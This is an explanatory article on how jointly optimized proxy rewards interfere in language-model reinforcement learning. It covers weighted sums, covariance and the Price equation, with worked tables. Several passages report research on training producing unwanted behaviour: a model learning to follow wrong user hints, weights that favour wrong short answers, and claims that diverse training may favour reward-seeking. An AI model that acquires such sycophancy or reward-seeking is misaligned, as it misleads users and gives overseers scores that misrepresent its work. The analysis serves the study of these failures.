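# How jointly optimized proxy objectives interfere with one another, and why the effects are uneven

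## Proxy rewards, weighted sums and how a model is trained on them

Interference between objectives can occur when developers train one AI model on several measures at once, and it means that some scores rise while others fall. It matters most for language models, which developers usually finish training with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, an automatic procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers want responses that are correct, brief, clear and safe, but they can measure few of these qualities directly. They therefore give each quality a proxy, a measurable reward that stands in for it, and train the model on all the proxies together. Because the proxies only partly overlap, training the model to score higher on one also changes its scores on the others, sometimes lowering them. These effects can differ in size, so rewarding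 brevity may affect correctness more than rewarding correctness affects brevity.

Most of the vocabulary comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, a field that developed around problems such as running reservoirs and wind farms. It has only recently been applied to language models. Lu and Jiang (2026) describe *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* as the first systematic study of how different ways of combining rewards perform in language models.

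### Policies, rewards and proxies

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every action available in a situation. For a language model, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, the situation is a prompt, the action is an entire response, and the policy is the model itself. A reward is a number for one response to one prompt. Some rewards come from a short program, for instance one that checks a final answer against an answer key. Others come from a reward model, a second neural network that developers fit to human judgments. Raters compare two responses and pick the better one, and the network learns scores r such that

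probability that raters prefer a to b = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)).

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction.

The running example is a model that answers mathematics problems and is rewarded for being correct, short and clear. Lu and Jiang trained several models on these three rewards, each computed by a rule that returns 1 or 0. A response counts as correct if its last boxed answer matches the reference. It counts as clear if it has a boxed answer and visible steps, meaning at least two list items or two words such as "first" and "then". It counts as short if it has fewer tokens (word pieces) than the running average of all responses in training so far. Lu and Jiang mostly avoided learned reward models because scoring errors would have added noise.

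Even these simple rules are only proxies. A muddled response that contains "first" and "then" is still scored as clear. The maximum length that counts as short falls as responses get shorter, so a length that earns the reward early in training may not earn it later.

Developers combine proxies because training on a single one can degrade anything it does not measure. When Lu and Jiang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model only to give short responses, its responses shrank to about two tokens and its accuracy was zero. Commercial developers use more proxies. After an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its reward signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written behavior rules and whether users like the answer. It added that the relative weighting of these signals shapes the resulting behavior.

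### The weighted sum and the training loop

Reinforcement learning needs one number per response. Turning several rewards into one number is scalarization, and the usual form is a weighted sum:

s = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r₁ to rₙ are the proxy scores, w₁ to wₙ are weights that the developer picks, and s is the total score. Adding the scores this way assumes that a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. With equal weights, an extra point of clarity offsets a lost point of correctness, which few users of a mathematics tutor would accept. Developers can instead multiply the rewards, for example, so that one very low score sharply lowers the total, but the weighted sum is simple and remains the common choice.

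Training then repeats a short loop. The model writes several responses to one prompt, and the scoring procedure gives each response its proxy scores and its total. Suppose four responses score as follows, with every weight set to 1.

| Response | Correct | Short | Clear | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long worked solution, right answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B: brief worked solution, right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1 |
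| C: bare guess, wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| D: brief worked solution, wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A response's advantage is how much better it scored than the average for its prompt. In its basic form, it is the response's total minus the group mean. The update changes the model's parameters to make each response more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. Here B becomes more likely and C less likely. A and D have zero advantage and contribute nothing, even though A is a long right answer and D is a short wrong one, so the total fails to separate them. If the developer doubles the weight on shortness, the totals become 2, 4, 2 and 3, with a mean of 2.75. A's advantage is then −0.75 and D's is +0.25, so training on this prompt would make the right answer less likely and the wrong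 one more likely.

Algorithms differ in how they estimate the average. Some train another network to predict it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is widely used for language models, takes the mean of the sampled group, as in the table. It then divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which changes B's advantage from 1 to about 1.41.

Developers often add a restraint to the loop, a penalty on distance from the starting model. The measure of distance is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. To estimate it, one takes responses that the current model writes, finds the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives each of them, subtracts the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gives it, and averages the differences. The result is zero when the two models behave identically. It is large when the trained model often writes things that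 the starting model would almost never have written. Training then maximizes

average total score − β × KL divergence,

where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. Lambert derives the policy that solves this problem exactly: it multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(s/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the four responses were the only possible ones and started at 25% each, a β of 1 would lift B to about 53%, and a β of 0.1 would lift it above 99.9%.

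Developers use the penalty because a starting model already has many abilities worth keeping, and because a proxy is least reliable on responses unlike any its designers examined. Lambert notes that the penalty has become less common as developers moved to rewards that a program can check, and that many setups for training reasoning models don't use it.

### Variance, covariance and correlation

Whether a bundle works well depends on how the proxies vary together. The variance of a single score measures its spread, and is the average squared distance of the responses' scores from their mean. Correctness has a variance of 0.25 in the table. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 0.50, and is in the same unit as the score.

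Covariance measures whether two scores rise and fall together. It is the average, across responses, of the distance from the mean on one score times the distance from the mean on the other. For correctness and shortness, the four products are −0.375, +0.125, −0.125 and −0.125, so the covariance is −0.125, which means the short responses in this set tend to be wrong. Correctness and clarity have a covariance of +0.125. Correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so it has no unit and lies between −1 and +1. It is about −0.58 for correctness and shortness, and about +0.58 for correctness and clarity.

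These figures are within-prompt, since all four responses answer the same question. The sign of the covariance may be different over a whole dataset. Responses to hard problems tend to be both long and wrong, so short responses can look more accurate overall even if they are less accurate on any single problem. Advantages compare responses to the same prompt, so the within-prompt covariance is the one that matters for training. Lu and Jiang prove that the sign of a proxy's within-prompt covariance with the total score, averaged over prompts, determines whether the proxy rises or falls in a small enough step.

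### Real trade-offs and avoidable losses

Multi-objective reinforcement learning separates unavoidable losses from avoidable ones by comparing policies on all objectives at once. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) says that one policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. Some papers, such as *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), use "front" only for the scores of these policies and call the policies themselves the Pareto set. A policy on the front can improve on one objective only by getting worse on another. If a policy is below the front, a better one exists that training has failed to find.

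In the table, response B is right, short and clear, so a policy that always writes B dominates every other policy for this prompt. Correctness and shortness therefore don't trade off here, although they correlate at −0.58 among the samples. A negative correlation describes the responses a model currently writes, and the model may be able to write better ones.

Suppose instead that the problem is too hard for the model to solve briefly, so B is unavailable. The best remaining policies write A some fraction p of the time and D otherwise. Correctness is then p and shortness is 1 − p, so raising one lowers the other, and the weights decide where the model ends up. The highest total comes from always writing A if correctness weighs slightly more than shortness, and from always writing D if it weighs slightly less. A KL penalty makes this switch more gradual. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective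 Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) warn engineers about this kind of behavior, noting that doubling the reward for power output in a control system does not simply double the power. In practice engineers guess at weights, train, look at the result and guess again, which Hayes and colleagues call semi-blind.

In principle the weighted sum is less limited than this suggests. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that training on a weighted sum can reach any point on the front. This is because the set of attainable scores is convex. If two policies are available, so is every mixture of them, and the front has no concave sections for a weighted sum to miss. Lu and Jiang reply that the proof needs strong assumptions. The proof also concerns where the best policy lies, and a training run may stop well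 short of it. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that mixing the rewards is itself the problem, because combining them into a single number makes conflicting preferences compete inside each update. The resulting compromise, on this account, does worse than necessary on every preference.

A full-sized language model has far too many possible policies for anyone to draw the front, so the evidence for avoidable losses is indirect. Lu and Jiang used the same training procedure on two small Qwen2.5 models and on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Accuracy fell from its peak on the Qwen2.5 models, but correctness, shortness and clarity all rose together on Qwen3-1.7B-Base under most of the methods they tried. The three rewards are evidently compatible for some models, but this doesn't prove that the Qwen2.5 models could have improved on all three. Proving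 that would require finding a policy that is reachable from the same starting model and dominates the one training produced.

### Defining interference and asymmetry

Interference occurs when joint training improves at least one objective while another gets worse. This definition covers both real trade-offs and avoidable losses, which is useful because someone observing a training run can seldom tell which is happening.

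Lu and Jiang judge whether a proxy has worsened by comparing it with its own peak. They count a proxy as suffering interference if it falls from that peak by more than the usual jitter between evaluations and by more than 15% of the range it has covered, while at least one other proxy improves after the peak. They chose 15% because accuracy fell by at most 11% of its range when they trained on accuracy alone, and by 23% to 45% in the joint runs they compared with it. A proxy can meet this test and still finish far above where it began. For example, with equal weights on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy rose from 0.02 to about 0.50 and then fell to 0.36.

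Asymmetry means that optimizing proxy A changes proxy B by a different amount than optimizing B changes A. The two runs must be comparable, for example in number of steps or in KL divergence from the starting model. Even then, asymmetry has no meaning without a stated unit for the changes. For example, if both runs start from the means in the table, training on clarity alone might raise correctness from 0.50 to 0.60, while training on correctness alone might raise clarity from 0.75 to 0.85.

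| Unit | Effect of clarity on correctness | Effect of correctness on clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviations | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Share of the possible gain | 20% | 40% |

The effects are equal in raw scores and differ slightly in standard deviations. As a share of the possible gain, the effect on clarity is twice the effect on correctness, because clarity could rise by only 0.25 and correctness by 0.50.

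None of the three units is right for every purpose. Raw scores are hard to compare when one of the rewards comes from a reward model. One point of correctness is the difference between a wrong answer and a right one, while a one-point difference in a reward model's score means a predicted 73% chance that raters prefer the higher-scoring response. Standard deviations put both on a common scale, but they change during training as the model's responses grow more alike. The share of the possible gain requires a maximum score, which a reward model doesn't have. Even for correctness, the top of the scale may be a poor choice of maximum, since Lu and Jiang's model peaked at only about 0.59 when trained on accuracy alone. With 0.59 as the maximum, the hypothetical rise from 0.50 to 0.60 would be slightly more than the entire possible gain.

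## How raising the total score moves each proxy

A training step changes how often the model gives each response. If the scoring rules stay the same, a proxy's average changes only because of these shifts. It rises as responses that score well on it become more common and falls as they become rarer. Lu and Jiang derived a formula from this that predicts the change in each proxy from its covariance with the total score. The formula also shows how a proxy can fall even when the developer gives it a positive weight.

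### The covariance rule

The derivation starts from an idealized training step. For a single prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the current model gives response y, and s(y) the total score of y. The step replaces p with the distribution that maximizes

average total score − (1/η) × KL divergence from p.

This resembles the training objective with the penalty β, except that the penalty now ties the model to where it was one step ago, not to where training began. The number η (eta) is the step size. A small η makes the penalty heavy, so the model hardly moves. The solution has the form that Lambert derives, with η in place of 1/β:

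p⁺(y) = p(y) e^(η s(y)) / Z

Here p⁺(y) is the new probability of y, and Z is the average of e^(ηs) over the model's current responses, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A response with zero probability stays at zero, so the step can only reweight responses the model already gives some probability.

For small η, e^(ηs) is close to 1 + ηs, and Z is close to 1 + ηs̄, where s̄ is the mean total score. Dividing one by the other gives

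p⁺(y) ≈ p(y) [1 + η (s(y) − s̄)].

The difference s(y) − s̄ is the response's advantage in its basic form, so each response gains or loses probability in proportion to its advantage. To get the new mean of proxy i, multiply each new probability by the response's score rᵢ(y) and add up the results:

new mean of rᵢ ≈ old mean of rᵢ + η × average of rᵢ(y) (s(y) − s̄).

The average on the right is the covariance of rᵢ and s. (The definition of covariance also subtracts the mean of rᵢ, but this makes no difference because s − s̄ averages to zero.) Averaging over prompts gives the covariance rule:

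change in proxy i ≈ η × average over prompts of Cov(rᵢ, s).

The error is of order η², so halving the step size η cuts it to about a quarter. A prompt whose responses all have the same total score contributes nothing, no matter how much they differ on the individual proxies.

When the total is a weighted sum, the covariance splits into one term per proxy:

Cov(rᵢ, s) = w₁Cov(rᵢ, r₁) + w₂Cov(rᵢ, r₂) + … + wₙCov(rᵢ, rₙ).

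The term that pairs proxy i with itself equals the proxy's weight times its variance, so it can't be negative if the weight is positive. Any of the other terms can be negative, and if their sum is negative enough to outweigh the proxy's own term, the proxy falls, even though every point of it adds to the model's reward.

The four responses to the mathematics problem show the terms at work. With every weight set to 1, they are:

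| Change in | Term from correctness | Term from shortness | Term from clarity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +0.250 | −0.125 | +0.125 | +0.250 |
| Shortness | −0.125 | +0.188 | −0.063 | 0 |
| Clarity | +0.125 | −0.063 | +0.188 | +0.250 |

A step with η = 0.1 therefore raises correctness and clarity by about 0.025 each but leaves shortness unchanged, even though shortness carries a third of the weight. The reward for shortness pushes it up, but the rewards for correctness and clarity together push it down by the same amount, because the only long response in the set is both correct and clear.

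If the weight on shortness is w and the other weights stay at 1, correctness changes by about η(0.375 − 0.125w). Doubling the weight on shortness slows the rise in correctness but doesn't reverse it, because the brief right answer gains more probability than the long right answer loses. Correctness falls only when w exceeds 3.

The weighted sum of the proxies' covariances with the total score s equals the variance of s, which is never negative. A small enough step therefore raises the total unless, for every prompt, all responses have the same total score. If all the weights are positive, at least one proxy must rise with the total, but all the others can fall.

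### A correct long answer against a wrong short one

Lu and Jiang illustrate the rule with a prompt that has only two possible responses, one better and one worse on a given objective. Suppose the first is a correct long answer, with an accuracy of 1 and a brevity of 0.2, and the second is a wrong short answer, with an accuracy of 0 and a brevity of 1. Let accuracy have weight w and brevity 1 − w. The totals are then

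correct long answer: w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.8w

wrong short answer: 1 − w.

The wrong answer has the higher total whenever w is below 0.8/1.8, or about 0.444. At w = 0.4, for example, the total is 0.60 for the wrong answer and 0.52 for the correct one.

If the model initially gives each answer half the time, accuracy has a variance of 0.25 and a covariance of −0.20 with brevity. Its covariance with the total is 0.4 × 0.25 − 0.6 × 0.20 = −0.02. With η = 1, the rule predicts that one step will lower accuracy from 0.50 to 0.48, matching the exact reweighting to three decimal places.

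Each later step multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e^(0.60 − 0.52), or about 1.08. After 50 steps the odds are e⁴ to 1, roughly 55 to 1, and the model gives the wrong answer 98% of the time. Accuracy has dropped from 0.50 to 0.02 and brevity has risen from 0.60 to 0.99, but a developer who watched only the total would see a slow, steady improvement from 0.56 to 0.60.

Smaller steps would not help, since with η = 0.1 the model reaches the same place in 500 steps. A modest change in the weights would help, because at w = 0.5 the correct answer has the higher total, and 50 steps with η = 1 raise its probability above 99%.

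### The Price equation

Biologists have long used a more general version of this rule, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait in a population changes between generations under natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for a model in training. The population consists of pairs of a prompt and a response, and how common a pair is depends on how often the model gives that response to that prompt. A trait is any property that can be scored, such as length, politeness or agreement with the user.

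Let z be a pair's trait score, and let ω (omega) be the pair's probability after the update divided by its probability before. A pair with ω = 1.1 has become 10% more common. Under the old probabilities ω averages exactly 1, because the new probabilities also have to add up to 1. The new average of the trait is the old-probability average of ω times the new score, z + Δz. Subtracting the old average leaves

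change in the trait's average = Cov(ω, z) + average of ωΔz.

The first term is selection, the effect of some responses becoming more common and others less common. The second is transmission, the effect of a response's own score changing. In biology, transmission covers differences between parents and their offspring.

The covariance rule comes from applying the Price equation with proxy i as the trait. The scoring rule is fixed, so Δz is zero and only selection remains. For the idealized step, ω is about 1 + η(s − s̄). Constants have no covariance with anything, so Cov(ω, rᵢ) is about η Cov(s, rᵢ). The Price equation itself is exact and holds for updates of any size from any algorithm, provided the update only gives probability to responses that already had some.

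The Price equation's transmission term matters for proxies whose scoring changes during training. For example, Lu and Jiang's shortness reward has a moving cutoff, and they point out that measured conciseness can fall even as responses get shorter. When this happens, selection raises the score, but transmission lowers it by more. A developer who refits a reward model partway through training also creates a transmission term, because old responses then get new scores.

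### Traits that the reward leaves out

The Price equation also applies to traits that are not part of the reward. Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for cases where training amplifies or suppresses a trait that the reward does not explicitly target. They compare it to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred for tameness alone, which within a few generations also had floppy ears and spotted coats. In a weighted sum, a hitchhiking trait has a weight of zero, so its covariances with the rewarded proxies determine whether it rises or falls. In the four-response example, training on correctness alone would raise clarity by about 0.125η and lower shortness by the same amount.

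Soubki and colleagues first tested this on a policy small enough to compute exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Every action had a hidden quality, and better actions earned the reward more often. Some actions also had a trait that was not part of the reward. They varied how common the trait was and how strongly it correlated with quality, then ran 2,000 GRPO updates. The trait spread when its correlation with quality was positive and declined when it was negative, although the reward was the same in every setting.

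When calculated exactly, the summed selection terms matched the trait's actual path, as they must because the equation is an identity. Estimating them from samples was a more informative test, since sampling is the only option for a full-sized language model. With at least 64 sampled actions per update, the summed estimate ended within about 0.005 of the true change. Smaller samples gave errors of up to 0.024.

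The second experiment studied sycophancy, here a tendency to adopt the user's suggestion, in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The model answered arithmetic questions with four options. In five training conditions, each prompt included a hint such as "My guess is B," which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. A sixth condition had no hints. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, and each update used 16 new questions with eight responses per question.

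To measure sycophancy, Soubki and colleagues gave the model 512 further questions, each in two versions with different wrong hints. The sycophancy score is how often the model chose a wrong option when the hint named it, minus how often it chose that option when the hint named a different wrong one. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1. By the end of training, models from the 50%, 75% and 90% conditions followed almost every wrong hint, while models from the other three conditions scored near 0. The summed selection terms came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

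The covariance rule accounts for most of this split. Consider a model that guesses all four options equally often. When the hint is right, copying it and being correct are the same event, and their covariance is 0.25 × 0.75, or about +0.188. When the hint is wrong they never coincide, and the covariance is −0.063. The average over prompts depends on how often each case occurs:

| Hint is right | Average covariance of copying with the reward | Measured result after training |
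|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.038 | Hints have almost no effect |
| 25% | 0 | Hints have almost no effect |
| 50% | +0.063 | Follows almost every wrong hint |
| 75% | +0.125 | Follows almost every wrong hint |
| 90% | +0.163 | Follows almost every wrong hint |

Copying the hint raises the average reward whenever hints are more accurate than chance, and a hint that is right half the time is twice as accurate as a guess. The calculation also implies that training with 10% accurate hints should teach the model to avoid the hinted option, but the final measurements don't show that. The experiment is still strong evidence that an unwanted trait can spread under a flawless reward. The reward gave no credit for a wrong answer that matched the hint, but the training questions made agreeing with the hint a useful shortcut, and the model kept using it when the hints were wrong.

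Which traits spread depends on the mix of training tasks as well as on the reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward itself. *Physics of RL*, an essay based on a toy mathematical model, similarly hypothesizes that reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. The covariance rule suggests a reason, because it averages over prompts. A habit of working out what earns reward could covary positively with reward on every prompt, while a trick that works on one kind of task does so only on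 prompts of that kind.

### Where the rule stops holding

The covariance rule is accurate only for small steps. In the four-response example with equal weights, it predicts no change in shortness for any η, but the exact reweighting with η = 1 raises shortness from 0.75 to 0.80.

Even when every step is small, the covariances change during training because they are computed over the responses the model currently writes. A proxy can therefore rise early in training and fall later, even if the weights stay the same. Suppose the mathematics problem is too hard to answer both briefly and correctly, which leaves three responses, and that correctness and clarity each have a weight of 1 and shortness has a weight of 1.2.

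| Response | Total | Share at the start | After 35 steps | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long worked solution, right answer | 2.0 | 10% | 29% | 12% | 2% |
| Brief worked solution, wrong answer | 2.2 | 10% | 57% | 88% | 98% |
| Bare guess, wrong answer | 1.2 | 80% | 14% | 0% | 0% |

The step size here is 0.1. At the start, most responses are bare guesses and the mean total is 1.38. The right answer's total is 2.0, well above the mean, so it gains probability. As the guesses disappear, the mean climbs. It passes 2.0 around step 35, and correctness then declines because the right answer is below average. A developer who measured the covariance only at the start would have expected correctness to keep rising.

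A third experiment by Soubki and colleagues points to the same limit in a real network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features, to follow 15 features while a 2-billion-parameter model trained on word problems for 20 updates, with reward only for correct answers. Features that had correlated positively with correctness before training generally became more active, and those that had correlated negatively generally became less active. But these changes leveled off after three to five updates, while accuracy on the training problems kept improving. The initial correlation indicated the direction of a feature's change but not its size.

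The Price equation tracks such changes closely, with a correlation of 0.98 between estimated and measured changes per update in that experiment, because it uses the probabilities that the updated model assigns. Those probabilities are available only after the update, so Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them. The covariance rule can forecast them because it needs only the current model's responses and scores, but it assumes that the update will closely resemble the ideal reweighting.

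The derivation lets the probability of every response move independently, but in a neural network all the probabilities depend on the same parameters, so training on one prompt also alters the responses to others. This may partly explain why the rule misses some declines. In Lu and Jiang's runs on programming and summarization, one objective fell even though its mean covariance with the total was positive. Accuracy in mathematics also fell from its peak, although almost no training prompts had a negative covariance. Lu and Jiang attribute these mismatches to the fact that the rule describes only a single step. That explanation seems incomplete, because steps that each raise a score should add up to a rise. But an average over a whole run may hide a late change of sign, and the declines were measured on test problems, whereas the covariances came from training problems.

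Clipping is another departure from the ideal step. GRPO may update the model several times on one batch of responses, so the model drifts from the version that generated them. For each token, the algorithm divides the current probability by the probability when the response was generated. A token stops contributing to the update if this ratio exceeds 1 + ε in a response with a positive advantage, or falls below 1 − ε in one with a negative advantage. With ε = 0.2, a token that began at 50% in a response with a positive advantage stops contributing once its probability passes 60%.

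Lu and Jiang show when a proxy still improves despite this. Call the rate at which an update raises the proxy its margin. Then

margin with clipping ≥ margin without clipping − (sensitivity of the proxy) × (size of the part that clipping removes).

The sensitivity measures how strongly the proxy responds to changes in the model. The sensitivity and the removed part are both lengths in a geometry that weights a parameter change by how much it alters the model's output probabilities. If the right-hand side is positive, a small enough step still raises the proxy. If it is negative, the proxy may rise or fall, because the inequality gives only a lower bound.

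The part removed by clipping is large when many ratios lie outside the window, especially on responses with large advantages. Developers can limit it by adjusting the learning rate or normalizing the rewards. A proxy that barely covaries with the total has a small margin, so a little clipping voids the guarantee for it. COVER, Lu and Jiang's method for adjusting weights during training, therefore tracks each proxy's covariance with the advantages that remain after clipping, not with the total score.

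## Why the effects are uneven

Under the covariance rule, two proxies change each other's raw scores by the same amount per unit of weight, for a small enough step. Proxy j contributes wⱼCov(rᵢ, rⱼ) to the change in proxy i, and proxy i contributes wᵢCov(rⱼ, rᵢ) to the change in proxy j. The two covariances are equal because the deviations can be multiplied in either order. In the four-response example, rewarding correctness lowers shortness by 0.125η, and rewarding shortness lowers correctness by the same amount.

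A real network has the same symmetry. A small training step moves the parameters along the gradient of one objective, the direction in which that objective rises fastest. Its effect on a second objective is about η times the inner product of the two gradients, which one gets by multiplying them component by component and adding up. That number doesn't depend on the order either. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, derive a version for single responses. Training on a response y to problem x changes the log-probability of another response y′ to problem x′ by about

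η × K × A(x, y),

where K is the inner product of the gradients of the two log-probabilities and A(x, y) is the advantage of y. K is the same in both directions, but the advantage belongs only to the response that training uses. If y has an advantage of 2 and y′ has an advantage of 0.1, y moves y′ twenty times as much as y′ moves y.

Unequal weights are the obvious cause of uneven effects, since doubling a proxy's weight doubles its contribution to the joint objective. Effects can also be uneven when the weights are equal.

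### Differences in spread

A hypothetical bundle has two proxies, each with a weight of 1. One is a reward-model score with a standard deviation of 1. The other is a correctness check that the model passes about 4% of the time, which gives it a standard deviation of about 0.2. If their correlation is −0.3, their covariance is 1 × 0.2 × (−0.3) = −0.06.

| Proxy | Term from itself | Term from the other proxy | Change, in units of η |
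|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score | +1.00 | −0.06 | +0.94 |
| Correctness | +0.04 | −0.06 | −0.02 |

The cross terms are necessarily equal, but the proxies' own variances differ. The reward-model score has 25 times the variance of correctness, so a push large enough to make correctness fall has little effect on the reward-model score.

Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the two standard deviations and ρ (rho) the correlation. With equal weights of 1, the change in proxy 2 is

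η(σ₂² + ρσ₁σ₂) = ησ₂(σ₂ + ρσ₁),

which is negative when ρ is below −σ₂/σ₁. In the example the threshold is −0.2, so a correlation of −0.3 is enough. For the reward-model score to fall, ρ would have to be below −σ₁/σ₂, or −5, which is impossible. In a bundle of two equally weighted proxies, only the one with the smaller spread can fall. If the weights differ, the same condition holds with w₁σ₁ and w₂σ₂ in place of σ₁ and σ₂.

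The relative size of the two cross-effects depends on the units. In standard deviations, the reward-model score lowers correctness by 0.3η and correctness lowers the reward-model score by 0.06η, whereas in raw scores the two effects are equal. Correctness falls overall in either unit. Dividing each score by its standard deviation before adding them prevents this fall, because both variances become 1, the covariance becomes −0.3, and each proxy rises by 0.7η. Normalizing each reward separately is a common remedy for this reason, although here it also makes a right answer worth five times as much relative to the reward-model score.

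A proxy with a large spread can also influence another proxy as much as a near-duplicate would, even when the two are almost unrelated. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) constructs a group of four responses with three rewards. Two of the rewards correlate at 0.98 and have variances of about 0.175. The third correlates at 0.11 with each of them but has a variance of 14.2, which is 91% of the variance of the total. Its covariance with either small reward is 0.173, while the covariance of the two near-duplicates is 0.171. By the covariance rule, the large reward therefore moves each small reward about as much as that reward's near-duplicate does. When each reward's movement is measured in its own standard deviations, the large reward moves each small one nine times as much as the small one moves it.

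### Blocs and double counting

Standardizing the proxies doesn't help when several of them move together. Suppose a developer rewards thoroughness, detail and brevity with equal weights, and each has a standard deviation of 1. Thoroughness and detail correlate at 0.8, and each correlates at −0.6 with brevity. The changes, in units of η, are:

| Change in | Term from thoroughness | Term from detail | Term from brevity | Sum |
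|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | +1.0 | +0.8 | −0.6 | +1.2 |
| Detail | +0.8 | +1.0 | −0.6 | +1.2 |
| Brevity | −0.6 | −0.6 | +1.0 | −0.2 |

The two proxies in any pair affect each other equally, but brevity falls while thoroughness and detail rise, because both of them push brevity down. Thoroughness and detail are each pushed down only by brevity, and they push each other up. More generally, a proxy that correlates at −r with each of k others changes by η(1 − kr), so it falls once k exceeds 1/r. At r = 0.6 two others are enough to make it fall, and at r = 0.3 it takes four. Dropping detail would let thoroughness and brevity rise by 0.4η each. Halving the weights on thoroughness and detail would also let brevity rise by 0.4η, while those two would rise by 0.3η each.

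When the members of a bloc measure one quality, the developer is counting it twice. Statisticians who rank countries on composite indices have long dealt with this problem. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains that if two collinear indicators have weights w₁ and w₂, the one dimension they measure gets a weight of w₁ + w₂. The usual response is to drop one indicator or reduce the weights, but the handbook warns against doing this because of a correlation alone. In an index of business readiness for the internet, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website correlated at 0.88 in 2003. The two may still measure different aspects of how firms adopt technology, in which case both should keep their full weight.

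A similar problem arises in language-model training when rubrics are used as rewards. A rubric is a list of criteria that a second language model checks one by one, and the reward can be the share of criteria met, with or without weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares two answers to a question about longer hours, one of which explains both benefits and drawbacks. With equal weights, the less informative answer scores higher because its recommendation meets three overlapping criteria. The paper proposes having a language model compare the criteria in pairs and giving more weight to those the model judges more important. This should work better against trivial criteria than against duplicates, because two copies of an important criterion would both receive a high weight.

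Criteria can overlap even when their wording does not show it. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) used five criteria that were meant to be distinct, but they covaried substantially over 210 attempts. Scores for data integrity and correct execution correlated at 0.74, and the paper concludes that the rubric probably measures two or three underlying factors. These correlations pool attempts at different tasks, so the within-prompt correlations that matter for training could be weaker or stronger. The paper also found that each criterion still added something to the decision to accept or reject a piece of work, much as the OECD's warning would suggest.

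Some repetition may even be useful. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a language model write criteria from the viewpoints of several roles, then deletes only exact duplicates. It keeps similar criteria on the grounds that agreement between roles can signal importance. That seems fair when the roles are independent, but a single language model may produce the same criterion in several roles because of its own tendencies.

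Dropping criteria at random rarely removes a requirement that appears in several of them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies training that leaves out random criteria so that the model can't overfit to any of them. If a requirement appears in r criteria and each is dropped with probability f, all of them are dropped with probability fʳ. With three copies and a 30% dropout rate, that happens 2.7% of the time. The paper therefore proposes grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a block, so that the whole requirement is dropped 30% of the time.

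### One-way dependence

A correlation is the same in both directions, but a logical dependence need not be. A program that passes all its tests must have run without error, whereas a program that runs may still fail its tests. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50% of a model's programs run and 10% pass. The covariance of running and passing is 0.10 − 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05, so the first small step is symmetric. The exact reweighting shows what happens as steps accumulate:

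| Step size × number of steps | Share that run, if only passing earns reward | Share that pass, if only running earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 50.5% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 57.3% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 19.1% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 20% |

Rewarding only passing eventually eliminates every program that fails, including all those that crash. Rewarding only running eliminates the crashes, but the share of non-crashing programs that pass stays at one in five. The effects are uneven even when both models have moved equally far from the starting model. Training only on running ends at a KL divergence of about 0.69 from the starting model and raises the pass rate by 10 points. At the same divergence, training only on passing has raised the share of programs that run by 27 points, to about 77%.

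Hu and colleagues use a chain of such rewards for code, with weights of 0.05 for valid syntax, 0.05 for compiling, 0.25 for running and 0.60 for passing every test. Each reward after the first requires the one before it. When they trained their smallest model with GRPO on these and three other rewards, the share of programs that ran rose from 61% to 88%, and the share that passed every test rose from 1.8% to 3.1%. Filtering out programs that crash would alone have raised the share that passed to about 2.5%. The remaining difference is about one problem on a test set of 228.

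The dependence between objectives can also be harmful in only one direction. When Lu and Jiang rewarded only shortness, they got two-token responses, which leave no room to work out an answer. Maximizing shortness therefore rules out most right answers, while maximizing correctness still allows reasonably short ones.

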